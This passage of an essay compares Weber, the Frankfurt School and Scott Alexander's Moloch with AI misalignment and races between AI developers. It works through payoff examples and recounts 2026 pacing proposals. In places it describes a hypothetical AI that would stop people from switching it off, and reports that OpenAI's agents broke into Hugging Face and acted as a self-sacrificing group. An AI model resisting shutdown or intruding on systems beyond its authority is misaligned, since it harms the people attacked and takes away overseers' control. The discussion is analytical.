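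By the 1940s Max Horkheimer, who directed the Institute, had lost that confidence. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) he distinguished *subjective reason*, which finds suitable means for purposes people already have, from *objective reason*, which asks whether the purposes themselves are reasonable. Plato used objective reason when he argued about what a good life is. In Horkheimer's account, Enlightenment thinkers used reason to attack religion and superstition, and then found that the idea of a rational purpose looked like one more superstition. Ideals such as justice and tolerance survived as habits, but their defenders could no longer call them true. Horkheimer complained that saying justice is better than injustice had come to sound as empty as saying red is more beautiful than blue. He did not believe philosophers could simply go back to Plato, but he never explained how reason might establish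 the right ends today.

*Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which Horkheimer wrote with Theodor Adorno while both were exiles in California, explains how mastery of nature turns into mastery of people. Human beings feared nature and wanted to control it, so they learned to disregard what is particular about each thing and to see a forest as so many cubic metres of timber. But people are part of nature too, so human beings end up counting and sorting workers in the same way. Mastering nature also takes discipline, since people who plan ahead have to suppress their impulses, and large projects need some people to give orders and others to carry them out.

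The book illustrates this with Odysseus's voyage past the Sirens in the *Odyssey*, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus plugs his crew's ears with wax so that they keep rowing, and has them tie him to the mast so that he can listen safely. Everyone survives, but the crew never hears the song and Odysseus cannot act on its beauty. Horkheimer and Adorno conclude that a person who suppresses everything in himself to survive loses sight of what he wanted to survive for.

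The step from nature to people is the weakest part of the argument. People owned slaves long before modern science, and a vaccine gives people power over a virus without obviously giving anyone power over other people. Jürgen Habermas, of the School's next generation, later objected that if reason is only domination, Horkheimer and Adorno have nothing left to criticise it with. They had tried to avoid this problem by saying in their preface that a free society is impossible without enlightened thinking, but most of the book makes it hard to see why.

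### Whether socialism would change anything

If calculation has crowded out purpose, it matters whether capitalism or modern organisation is responsible. *Marx and Weber*, an essay in New Politics, says both men thought accumulation had become a largely irrational end in itself. Marx counted on a revolution to end it, while Weber was resigned to it and thought a socialist revolution would make things worse.

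In *Socialism*, a 1918 lecture to army officers in Vienna, Weber answered the Marxist claim that workers are subordinate because they do not own their tools (Weber, 1967). He pointed out that a soldier does not own his artillery and a university scientist does not own the laboratory. He argued that modern equipment is too large for one user and takes discipline to operate, whoever owns it. If the state took over the mines, the miners would still take orders, and they could no longer look to the government for help against their employer. In an essay on parliament from the same period, Weber added that private and public officials at least keep each other in check, whereas state socialism would merge them into a single hierarchy. He saw a dictatorship of officials, not workers, on the way.

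Weber also made an economic argument against planning without money. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath wanted planners to calculate directly in tons and hours instead. Weber replied that without market prices for machines and raw materials, planners would have no common unit for comparing different ways of making the same thing. Ludwig von Mises made the same objection independently in 1920, and economists argued about it for decades.

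Marcuse gave his answer in 1964, at a sociologists' congress in Heidelberg for the centenary of Weber's birth. Weber had treated private enterprise and a workforce dependent on wages as technical requirements of modern industry. Marcuse argues that they are historical facts about who holds power, and that Weber made every alternative look irrational by building them into his definition of rationality. In Marcuse's view, what Weber called the fate of the West was a social arrangement that people had made and could undo. "The very concept of technical reason is perhaps ideological", Marcuse writes. He means that rulers' interests shape the design of machines, not just their use. For example, a car factory can have an assembly line whose speed only the manager controls, or one that any worker can stop.

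Marcuse concedes more to Weber than this suggests. He accepts that large industry separates workers from the means of production as a technical matter, and denies only that this makes their bondage necessary. Once machines do most of the work, he argues, the same separation could free people from drudgery. He also remarks in passing that countries calling themselves socialist had taken Western rationality to its extreme, which is close to what Weber had predicted. Habermas recounts in *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society* that Marcuse's colleagues Horkheimer and the economist Friedrich Pollock thought planning bureaucracies had replaced the market in both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Marcuse can reply that the Soviet Union was another form of domination and therefore no test of real socialism, but then it is hard to say what would count as a test. He is less convincing still on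 planning, because he argues that a fully planned economy would be more calculable than a capitalist one by Weber's own definition, but does not address the argument about prices.

Habermas replied to Marcuse in 1968 in the title essay of *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*. If domination is built into machines, a free society would need a different technology, and perhaps a different science that treated nature as a partner instead of as raw material. Marcuse sometimes hoped for this, but Habermas thought no such alternative existed. He argued that tools extend and replace the functions of the human body, first those of the hands and legs and eventually those of the brain. People will therefore need roughly this kind of technology as long as they have such bodies and must work to live.

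Habermas looked for the problem elsewhere, by distinguishing *work* from *interaction*. In work, people follow technical rules, which are judged by whether they succeed. In interaction, people follow norms that they expect of one another, which are judged by whether those concerned can accept the reasons for them. Engineers can decide how to build a dam, but whether to flood a village for it is a question of the second kind. When governments treat both questions as matters for experts, citizens stop arguing about whether to flood the village. Habermas agreed with Marcuse that technology then works as an ideology, because political choices come to look like technical necessities, but his remedy was free public discussion of what technical power is for.

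In *Marcuse & Habermas*, Agger sides with Marcuse and considers Habermas's position a retreat from Marx into reformism. In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, Feenberg thinks Marcuse was partly to blame for the trouble because he drew on two sources without stating clearly how they fit together. One was Marx's view that technical progress would benefit everyone once it was free of capitalism's demands, which hardly requires a new science. Marcuse's point still holds in a modest form. The manager's assembly line and the workers' line rely on the same physics, but the choice between them determines who gives orders.

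This dispute bears on the dependence claim, that AI is dangerous mainly because capitalist firms are building it. On Weber's view, nationalising an AI company would replace its managers with officials and remove a rival power that might have restrained those officials. Marcuse would expect a real improvement only if the new owners also redesigned the technology. Habermas would ask whether the public had any say in what the system was for, whoever owned it. The record of state-run technology since 1918 is better evidence on this question than their essays.

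### How far the theories match misalignment

Capital accounting most resembles a badly chosen objective. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) explains that AI researchers distinguish *outer alignment*, specifying the right objective for a system, from *inner alignment*, ensuring that the goal the system learns matches that objective. A baker who maximises profit while her neighbours go without bread resembles a failure of outer alignment, since she does exactly what her accounts reward. But an engineer chooses a reward as a stand-in for something she wants and can discover it was a poor one, whereas nobody chose profit as a stand-in for feeding the neighbours. If the baker wanted money and got it, the system is misaligned only from the point of view of people who never set its objective.

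Weber's Puritans offer a looser parallel with inner alignment, because a habit that people acquired for one aim outlived that aim. Their story differs from instrumental convergence, because the strawberry-picking AI keeps its final goal, whereas Weber describes people who continue to pursue the means after the final end has disappeared.

Horkheimer's distinction helps to explain why Chiang and AI researchers talk past each other. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is what Horkheimer called subjective reason. Bostrom argues that almost any amount of it can go with almost any final goal. Chiang was expecting objective reason when he found it odd that a brilliant machine would never ask whether its goal was good. Horkheimer would probably have taken Bostrom's definition as a symptom of the times, but it could still accurately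 describe a machine, since engineers can build a narrow reasoner even if philosophers deplore the narrowing of reason.

The two cases differ most in who pursues the wrong goal. A runaway AI would be an agent separate from the people it harmed, who would know that they did not want a planet of strawberries but would have lost the power to prevent one. In Weber and the Frankfurt School's account, people do the calculating themselves and gradually come to want what the system can supply. In *One Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse attributes social control to "Technology rather than Terror", by which he means efficiency and a rising standard of living. He had already argued, in a 1938 essay in *Negations*, that class society falsifies "the very wants themselves" as well as their satisfaction.

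This makes Marcuse's theory hard to test, because he can take complaints as evidence that the system oppresses people and contentment as evidence that the system has shaped it. People can object to extinction without a theory of false wants, but when Marcuse objects, on other people's behalf, to their shopping, he has to claim that he knows their interests better than they do.

People also fail to stop the two kinds of system for different reasons. The strawberry picker would prevent them from switching it off. Weber's bureaucracy does not resist, but people maintain it because they would go hungry without it. Since it serves whoever takes the top office, it is closer to the obedient AI that Chiang imagined in the hands of ExxonMobil than to the one Musk fears. Yet people could also lose control of AI by depending on it in the way Weber described. A country that ran its hospitals and power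 stations on an AI it had come to distrust might be unable to shut it down, even if the AI never resisted.

### Applying the Frankfurt School to AI

In the 1960s, Marcuse called computers a triumph of formal rationality because they "calculate everything, no matter what the purpose". He worried about political manipulation and about strategists who used computers to work out the chances of annihilation. Recent work in his tradition also tends to treat AI as an instrument. For example, *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) calls for a critical theory of AI that examines the computing infrastructure along with the images and texts it produces. The paper is about how generative AI affects culture and people's capacity for criticism, not whether anyone could shut such a system down.

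*AI Sprints* (2025) takes up Horkheimer and Adorno's argument that modern thought dissolves differences of quality into quantity. It warns that research with language models may speed this up, because computers favour knowledge that people can quantify and formalise. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it draws conclusions about scholarship too quickly from how the models work. A language model turns words into numbers internally, yet a historian can use it to read thousands of letters that she could never have put into a spreadsheet. Comparing studies done with and without such models would show whether the questions scholars ask have become narrower.

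*Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026) uses Marcuse to explain how AI tools can impose standardised methods on creative work. It also applies his belief that people could redesign technology around other values to a design process with freelancers. This use of Marcuse is practical but much smaller in scope than he had in mind, because freelancers who help to design a better tool still have to find clients in the same market.

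Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) opens with lines from the Sirens' song, followed by a sentence from Horkheimer and Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. The sentence describes thought as imitating the machine it has produced, "so that it can finally be replaced by the machine." It comes from a discussion of mathematics, where the complaint is that people have turned their own thinking into a procedure. That complaint applies rather well to a student who lets a chatbot write her essay, but it is worthless as evidence about superintelligence, because Horkheimer and Adorno were describing a change in people and had no view about what a machine might do by itself.

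In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a language model they named the Habermas Machine. It takes a group's written opinions, drafts a statement the members might all endorse, and revises the draft after they criticise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The result is useful, but the name overstates the system's resemblance to Habermas's theory. For Habermas, an agreement has authority because people have answered one another's reasons, and here the participants sent their reasons to a machine instead.

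## The view that competition, and not capitalism as such, is the problem

Weber blamed modern organisation for the loss of purpose that Marcuse blamed on capitalism. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) blamed competition itself, whether between companies or between cancer cells. Many people who worry about AI hold some version of this view, including some who think capitalism resembles a misaligned machine but do not want to abolish it.

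### Moloch

In Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* (1956), Moloch, the god to whom ancient peoples supposedly sacrificed their children, stands for whatever is destroying the minds of Ginsberg's generation. Ginsberg gives him windows for eyes and "running money" for blood, and many readers take him to be capitalism. Alexander agrees that capitalism is a big part of what the poem describes but doubts that it is the only part. He is more interested in a question he finds in the poem: if everyone hates the way things are, who keeps them that way? He answers that nobody has to, because people can trap one another without any villain.

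In "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule or speaks against one. Every citizen, including the leaders, hates the shocks, but nobody can safely be the first to stop.

Alexander's more realistic cases are multipolar traps like the one Stanciuc saw in Coxon's account of the AI companies. In one of them, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Once enough of them copy him, the lake is polluted again.

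Competitors can sometimes gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Those who do so get ahead, and the rest copy them or disappear. A sweatshop owner who would like to pay better wages would lose his customers to a cheaper rival. Countries buy missiles because their neighbours do. Among rats on a crowded island, those that give up art to look for food outbreed the artists. In each case the competitors end up about where they were relative to each other, but they have lost what they sacrificed.

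Alexander lists four things that have kept competition from making life unbearable already. The first is surplus. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to reach it can eat without fighting, and he thinks people today live in a similar period of plenty. The second is physical limits, since a slave owner who never lets his slaves eat or sleep gets less work out of them. The third is that competitors may have to please people to win. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia needs customers who like its coffee and workers who will accept its wages. The fourth is coordination, meaning an enforceable agreement. A government can order the fish farmers to run their filters, and students can shun classmates who cheat.

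Alexander expects technology to weaken all four. The coffee plantation treats its workers tolerably only because it needs them, and it would no longer need them if robots could pick coffee. If machines eventually do every job, most people will have no labour to sell and no wages to spend, so companies will have no reason to please them. Governments can restrain companies, but governments also compete with one another. Alexander concludes that the only lasting escape is a superintelligence, which he calls a Gardener, that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition.

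This conclusion fits badly with the argument before it. Developers would have to build the Gardener while racing each other, and by Alexander's reasoning, the one that takes longest to check its machine's values will probably lose. He hopes that a self-improving system will pull so far ahead that it has no rivals, but the prospect of permanent victory gives every developer more reason to hurry. He also compares the Gardener to an absolute monarch, who has supposedly won every competition and so has no incentive to sacrifice anything. But real monarchs depend on generals and, as Weber noticed, on officials. A superintelligence might depend on nobody, but then nobody could correct it if its makers got its values slightly wrong.

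### Accepting the likeness without opposing capitalism

Someone who accepts Alexander's diagnosis need not want a Gardener. They can also accept the likeness claim and still doubt that private ownership is the root of the problem. In a socialist economy, ministries would still compete for budgets and scientists for prestige, so abolishing private ownership would remove only one kind of competition.

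She may also think that capitalism is one of the better kinds of competition. Alexander considers it one of civilisation's greatest advances that companies have to satisfy customers to win, and politicians have to satisfy voters. He does not blame the sweatshop on greed, and he says that people do Marx a disservice when they summarise him as saying that capitalists are greedy. His remedy for the polluted lake is ordinary regulation.

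But even if competition is everywhere, it may be harsher in some places than in others. Alexander's list includes both cancer and American school districts, where parents take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools. A critic of capitalism can accept the whole list and still argue that markets are among the worst examples on it, or that they are the form of competition that matters for AI.

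### Two developers and a prize

An example with invented numbers shows how the trap would work for AI. Two developers are racing to build an advanced system, and each can be careful or fast. They split a prize worth 10 evenly if they choose the same speed, but if only one is fast, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each fast developer adds a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe destroys the prize and causes a loss of 20 to each developer's owners and 1,000 to everyone else.

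If both are careful, each gets 5. If only one is fast, there is a 95 per cent chance that the fast developer gets 9 and the careful one gets 1, and a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 20. The fast developer's expected payoff is 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 20 = 7.55, and the careful one's is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05. If both are fast, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and each has an expected payoff of 0.90 × 5 − 0.10 × 20 = 2.5.

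| Choices | First developer | Second developer | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the first is fast | 7.55 | −0.05 | −50 |
| Both fast | 2.5 | 2.5 | −100 |

Each developer gains 2.55 by going fast, whatever the other does. Its payoff rises from 5 to 7.55 if the other is careful, and from −0.05 to 2.5 if the other is fast. So both go fast and get 2.5 each, half of what they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Promising to be careful does not solve it, because a developer that believes its rival will be careful still does better by going fast.

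In the race, the owners lose 5 between them because they are in a trap. Everyone else loses 100, an externality that ending the trap would not necessarily remove. Suppose one company bought both developers. It would expect 10 if both were careful, 7.5 if one was fast and 5 if both were, so it would make both careful. A monopoly would therefore end this trap without ending capitalism. But if going fast with one project raised the monopolist's prize from 10 to 13, because the product would reach the market sooner, it would expect 0.95 × 13 − 0.05 × 40 = 10.35 and would go fast. It would gain 0.35, while everyone else would lose 50 on average. Since it would do this with no competitor, competition cannot be the whole problem.

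The trap also depends on how much the owners could lose. If each developer's owners would lose more than 71 in a catastrophe, instead of 20, each developer would do better to be careful whatever the other did. People who expected to die along with everyone else might well put their loss that high. A race to extinction would therefore happen only if the owners doubted the danger or thought their rivals would cause it anyway.

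Published models differ in design. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), whose full title refers to the "extreme policies" of AI models in idealised races, uses a game that Domingos and Han designed. In each of several rounds, two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe. Each earns 1.0 if both choose Safe and 2.0 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one earns 0.6. The company that has made more progress by the end wins 100, or they share it if they are level, but a winner may suffer a setback because of risks it took along the way.

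As in the example above, a company earns more in every round by going Unsafe, whatever its rival does. But two Unsafe companies also earn twice as much per round as two Safe ones, so there is a trap only if the risk of a setback at the end outweighs those earnings. Only the winner suffers the setback. This makes the game a reasonable test of how much players will risk with their own prize, but it leaves out harm to bystanders, which is the main reason anyone else worries about the race.

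*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, how bad an uncontrolled system would be and how uncertain the technology is. The paper cites work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who argue that the race is a *trust dilemma*, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will.

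The example above becomes a trust dilemma if each developer's owners would lose 100 in a catastrophe and one fast developer is enough to create the full 5 per cent risk, so that a second adds nothing. Against a careful rival, a developer gets 5 by being careful and 3.55 by being fast. Against a fast rival, it gets −4.05 by being careful and −0.25 by being fast. Each will be careful if it is sure the other will be, so inspections might be enough, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they are useless without penalties. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI race can be stopped is therefore about how much the competitors fear a catastrophe.

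### Whether the trap is a law of nature

Marx described the sweatshop owner's problem in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). He wrote that competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on each capitalist as "external coercive laws", whatever his good or ill will. He gave the example of 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, which asked Parliament in 1863 to restrict child labour. The owners said they deplored children's long working hours but could not end them by agreement among themselves because competition prevented it.

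For Marx these laws belonged to capitalism, and the socialist objection to Alexander is that he treats them as laws of nature. By finding the same pattern in rats and tumours, he makes an arrangement that people created look like one they cannot change. The historian Ellen Meiksins Wood illustrated the difference in *The Origin of Capitalism* (1999). Medieval peasants with secure land could sell a surplus if they had one. In early modern England, many tenants held leases at rents set by the market, and they had to produce as cheaply as their neighbours or lose the farm. Rivalry was ancient, but Wood thought that having to compete in a market to keep one's livelihood was new. Links' *The silent bomb* applies the same argument to the AI companies, saying that they cannot stop on their own because of "the structure of ownership and competition".

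The two-developer example helps show how much of this view is right. The 5 per cent risk might be a fact about the technology, but the 9-to-1 split depends on who may own a model, what patents protect and how quickly investors abandon the company in second place. If the law gave each developer half the prize regardless of speed, being careful would be worth more than being fast, by 5 to 3.75 against a careful rival and by 3.75 to 2.5 against a fast one. The trap disappears once the faster developer's share falls below about 6.3.

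So the socialist is right that people make this trap and can unmake it, but that doesn't mean they have to abolish capitalism to do so. A fine of 3 for going fast would also make both developers careful, and it would leave their shareholders in place. The potters wanted something like this, and Parliament extended the factory laws to them in 1864. A socialist can reply that companies rich enough to win an AI race are rich enough to stop such a fine from becoming law, but that claim about political power needs its own evidence.

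Alexander's defenders have a stronger reply when the competitors are countries. A legislature can change how two companies divide their gains, but not what two armies stand to win from each other. Arms races are older than capitalism, and the Soviet Union took part in the largest of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a state but struggles to do so across borders. Changing who owns AI companies could therefore end the race between OpenAI and Anthropic without ending the one between the United States and China. The international race is good evidence for Alexander's view, but the domestic one fits Marx's at least as well.

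### How people get out of traps

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying people who share a resource that they could easily ruin. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she showed that they often protect it without private owners or a government. Many economists had assumed that they needed one or the other.

Around 1970, fishers at Alanya in Turkey were fighting over the best spots, and after years of trial and error they agreed on a system. Each September they list everyone entitled to fish and every good location, and draw lots for the starting places. Each boat then moves one place east every day until January, and one place west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots. Policing takes almost no effort, because a fisher who finds someone else in his spot will complain at once. In the Swiss village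 of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids villagers to put more cows on the shared summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. The official who catches an offender keeps half the fine.

Ostrom looked for features that lasting arrangements had in common. The members know who belongs and have a say in the rules. They watch one another, and a first offence brings only a small penalty. She also described failures, including fisheries elsewhere in Turkey where larger and more divided groups never reached an agreement. Her evidence shows that people can escape traps without a Gardener, though not that traps are rare. It also fits poorly with the view that the only choice is between the market and the state, since the villagers of Törbel own their pasture in common and their gardens and vineyards privately.

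AI developers resemble Ostrom's fishers in that they are few and know each other well. But the fishers of Alanya could see a boat in the wrong place, whereas nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is computing. The fishers also suffered most of the harm when they fished badly, and could try again the next year. In the two-developer example, most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on people who have no part in the agreement, and a real catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. People can still learn from smaller accidents, as they did from the Hugging Face break-in. The comparison gives much more reason to hope for agreements about things that developers can see and recover from than for agreements about other things.

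Alexander may also have been too pessimistic about people. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* claims that many of his traps weaken if people are 95 per cent selfish rather than completely selfish. The two-developer example supports this. When a developer goes fast, it gains 2.55 and outsiders lose 50 on average, so its owners would be careful if they cared about strangers' losses a little over 5 per cent as much as their own. But they would also have to believe in the 5 per cent risk, and people who build something dangerous for a living may not. Unselfish people can also race if they think a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win.

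### What the developers did in 2026

Anthropic had promised since 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The two-developer example predicts this, because a developer that is level with its rival would give up most of the prize by being careful, while one that is far ahead would not.

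The change is weaker evidence about what kind of competition was responsible. A faster rival can take a company's customers, and it can also take the investors who pay for its computers, which is the pressure Marx had in mind. Anthropic may also have had an unselfish reason. Coxon said his colleagues believed that no one else would act responsibly, and people who believe that will think that pausing makes the world less safe.

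Other events that year fit the theory less well. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had paused its own training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes him as saying that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, in a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Both companies slowed down without waiting for their rivals to do the same, which nobody in a strict prisoner's dilemma would do. But the delays were temporary, and OpenAI's followed an alarming failure of its own. It seems that competition discourages caution but doesn't rule it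 out, at least for companies as large as these.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people had signed it at first, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted a way to slow development if that ever became necessary, but were not asking for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

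The letter closely resembles the potters' petition. In both, people who could not safely stop alone asked a government to make it possible for everyone to stop together. Ostrom would also recommend this as a first step, because an agreement that nobody can check is unlikely to last. But the signers gave up little, and the letter committed their employers to nothing. OpenAI's statement endorsing the idea, reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

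Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI more acute, and that the industry had to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted as a devoted group, sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

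He wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Current models show many of the faults that matter, so he thought even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

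Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, so that the evaluators could report incidents and check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei thought companies should start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation the most effective method because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

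These steps closely follow the logic of the trap. Anthropic acted alone on inspection, which gives a rival little advantage, but asked for agreement on speed, where acting alone would give a rival a large one. Even inspection proved difficult. The same blogger, Zvi, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. Such secrets are valuable because competitors would use them, and they are also private property, so Alexander and Marx could each cite this case as support.

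Amodei (2026) does not think competition always makes things worse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies compete to be safe. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. As in Alexander's coffee plantation example, competitors behave well because they need people who want them to. Amodei offers no figures, and he admits that Anthropic has the most influence when it is ahead, which also speeds up the field. The mechanism works only for practices that recruits or customers care about. OpenAI's harm to Hugging Face did not depend on anyone there being its customer, and *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that customers' choices put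 no price on that kind of harm.

American competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement among rivals to slow down could count as an illegal restriction of output or innovation under the Sherman Act. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that Amodei asked for a waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits. There is a good reason for restricting agreements among rivals. Two bakers who keep undercutting each other are in a multipolar trap, but their neighbours get cheap bread. Whether a government should help competitors out of a trap depends on how the trap affects everyone else. In the two-developer example, everyone else loses 100, but a real agreement to slow down might also protect the companies that sign it from newcomers.

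The third step is harder still. Amodei also wants to keep China from overtaking the United States, so his conditions for slowing down include restrictions on chip sales, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. According to The New Indian Express, agreements with China would rise through four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One intermediate level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on Cold War nuclear missile treaties. Satellites could help verify those treaties by counting missile silos, but nobody has yet built an instrument that can measure from outside how fast an AI is improving its successor.

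## How socialists and the wider left have answered

In 2026 hundreds of AI employees, and then the head of Anthropic, asked governments to help their industry slow down. Many socialists took this for advertising, even though a capitalist was admitting that competition is dangerous. Others had warned about runaway AI in socialist magazines for years, and some thought that the speed of development mattered less than who owned the AI. "The left" here includes socialists, who want to replace private ownership of large firms, and progressives, who mostly want governments to restrain it.

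### Warnings as hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims about a technology's power. For example, a critic who warns that an app can control people's minds is repeating the seller's exaggeration.

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take this view of extinction warnings in their book *The AI Con* (2025), and Bender gives a technical reason for it. A language model is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Bender and her colleagues called such a system a "stochastic parrot" because it joins words in likely patterns without reference to their meaning. She thinks more training will not help. Meaning connects words to things in the world, and she argues in a paper quoted in Dan Kagan-Kans's *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer,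 that a system trained only on words "cannot in principle" learn that connection. When someone asked Bender's co-author Timnit Gebru to debunk an account of the Hugging Face break-in, she replied that she had not spent decades in research to discuss whether the Cookie Monster was real, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

Bender's argument about meaning does not settle whether AI is dangerous. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without understanding anything, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face whether or not they knew what their words meant. To dismiss the danger, she also needs to claim that such systems will remain too unreliable to carry out a long, harmful plan. That engineering forecast could be wrong even if she is right about meaning.

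The British socialist Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the warnings are a sales pitch. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic would rather discuss the damage that AI is already doing. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, asked how AI would kill literally everyone, and whether a robot was supposed to make a virus in a secret laboratory. His question is fair, because instrumental convergence gives a reason why an AI might work against people but does not explain how it would succeed. People who believe in the danger often answer that an AI could pay or trick humans into doing the laboratory work.

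Some sceptics think AI can ruin workers even if it never works well. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, discussing his book on AI in Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), expects bosses to fire productive people and replace them with software that cannot do their jobs. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* adds that employers use the mere threat of replacement to push down pay, and that some have quietly rehired the people they said AI had replaced. On this view, the greatest danger to jobs is a crash, because so much of the American economy now depends on investment in AI.

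Other critics of the industry think that exposing hype is the wrong task. Blix points out in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* that calling something hype is a technical claim that it does not work as advertised. Blix regards AI as a series of political projects and thinks that ending all the exaggeration would solve hardly any of the problems. An employer who wants to monitor his staff constantly will want to do so even with modest software. Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) treats hype as a structural part of an economy led by venture capital, so correcting one false claim at a time would leave the source of the hype in place.

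### A real danger that profit makes worse

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a Jacobin cover story from early 2024, the American journalist Garrison Lovely argued instead that socialists should take extinction seriously because of what they already believe about capital (Lovely, 2024).

Lovely's argument starts from the companies' aim, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. An obedient AGI would be the worker employers dream of, because it would need no wages or rest and never join a union. Companies therefore have a reason to build it even if they think it might kill people. If it could also do the work of AI researchers, companies could run millions of copies and perhaps set off an intelligence explosion. Lovely answers the common suggestion that people would simply unplug a dangerous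 system by arguing that one powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange.

This last step gives the claimed likeness some practical implications. The owners of a dangerous system would protect it long before it had to protect itself, much as people maintain the bureaucracies Weber described because they depend on them.

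Lovely thought the bitter quarrel between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms hid a more important conflict, which he summed up as "capitalism versus humanity". It set trillion-dollar companies trying to make AI more powerful and profitable against civil society groups whose values often clash with profit.

The slogan is cruder than the argument. Lovely's opening examples fit the slogan badly because they are about belief more than money. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called efforts to protect humanity from AI "speciesist", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton said that people should not resist being succeeded by machines. People who think like that could also work in a state laboratory. Lovely's explanation of why companies have pursued AGI so hard is stronger. A firm that replaces its workers keeps the savings, while a government that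 allowed this would also have to deal with the unemployed.

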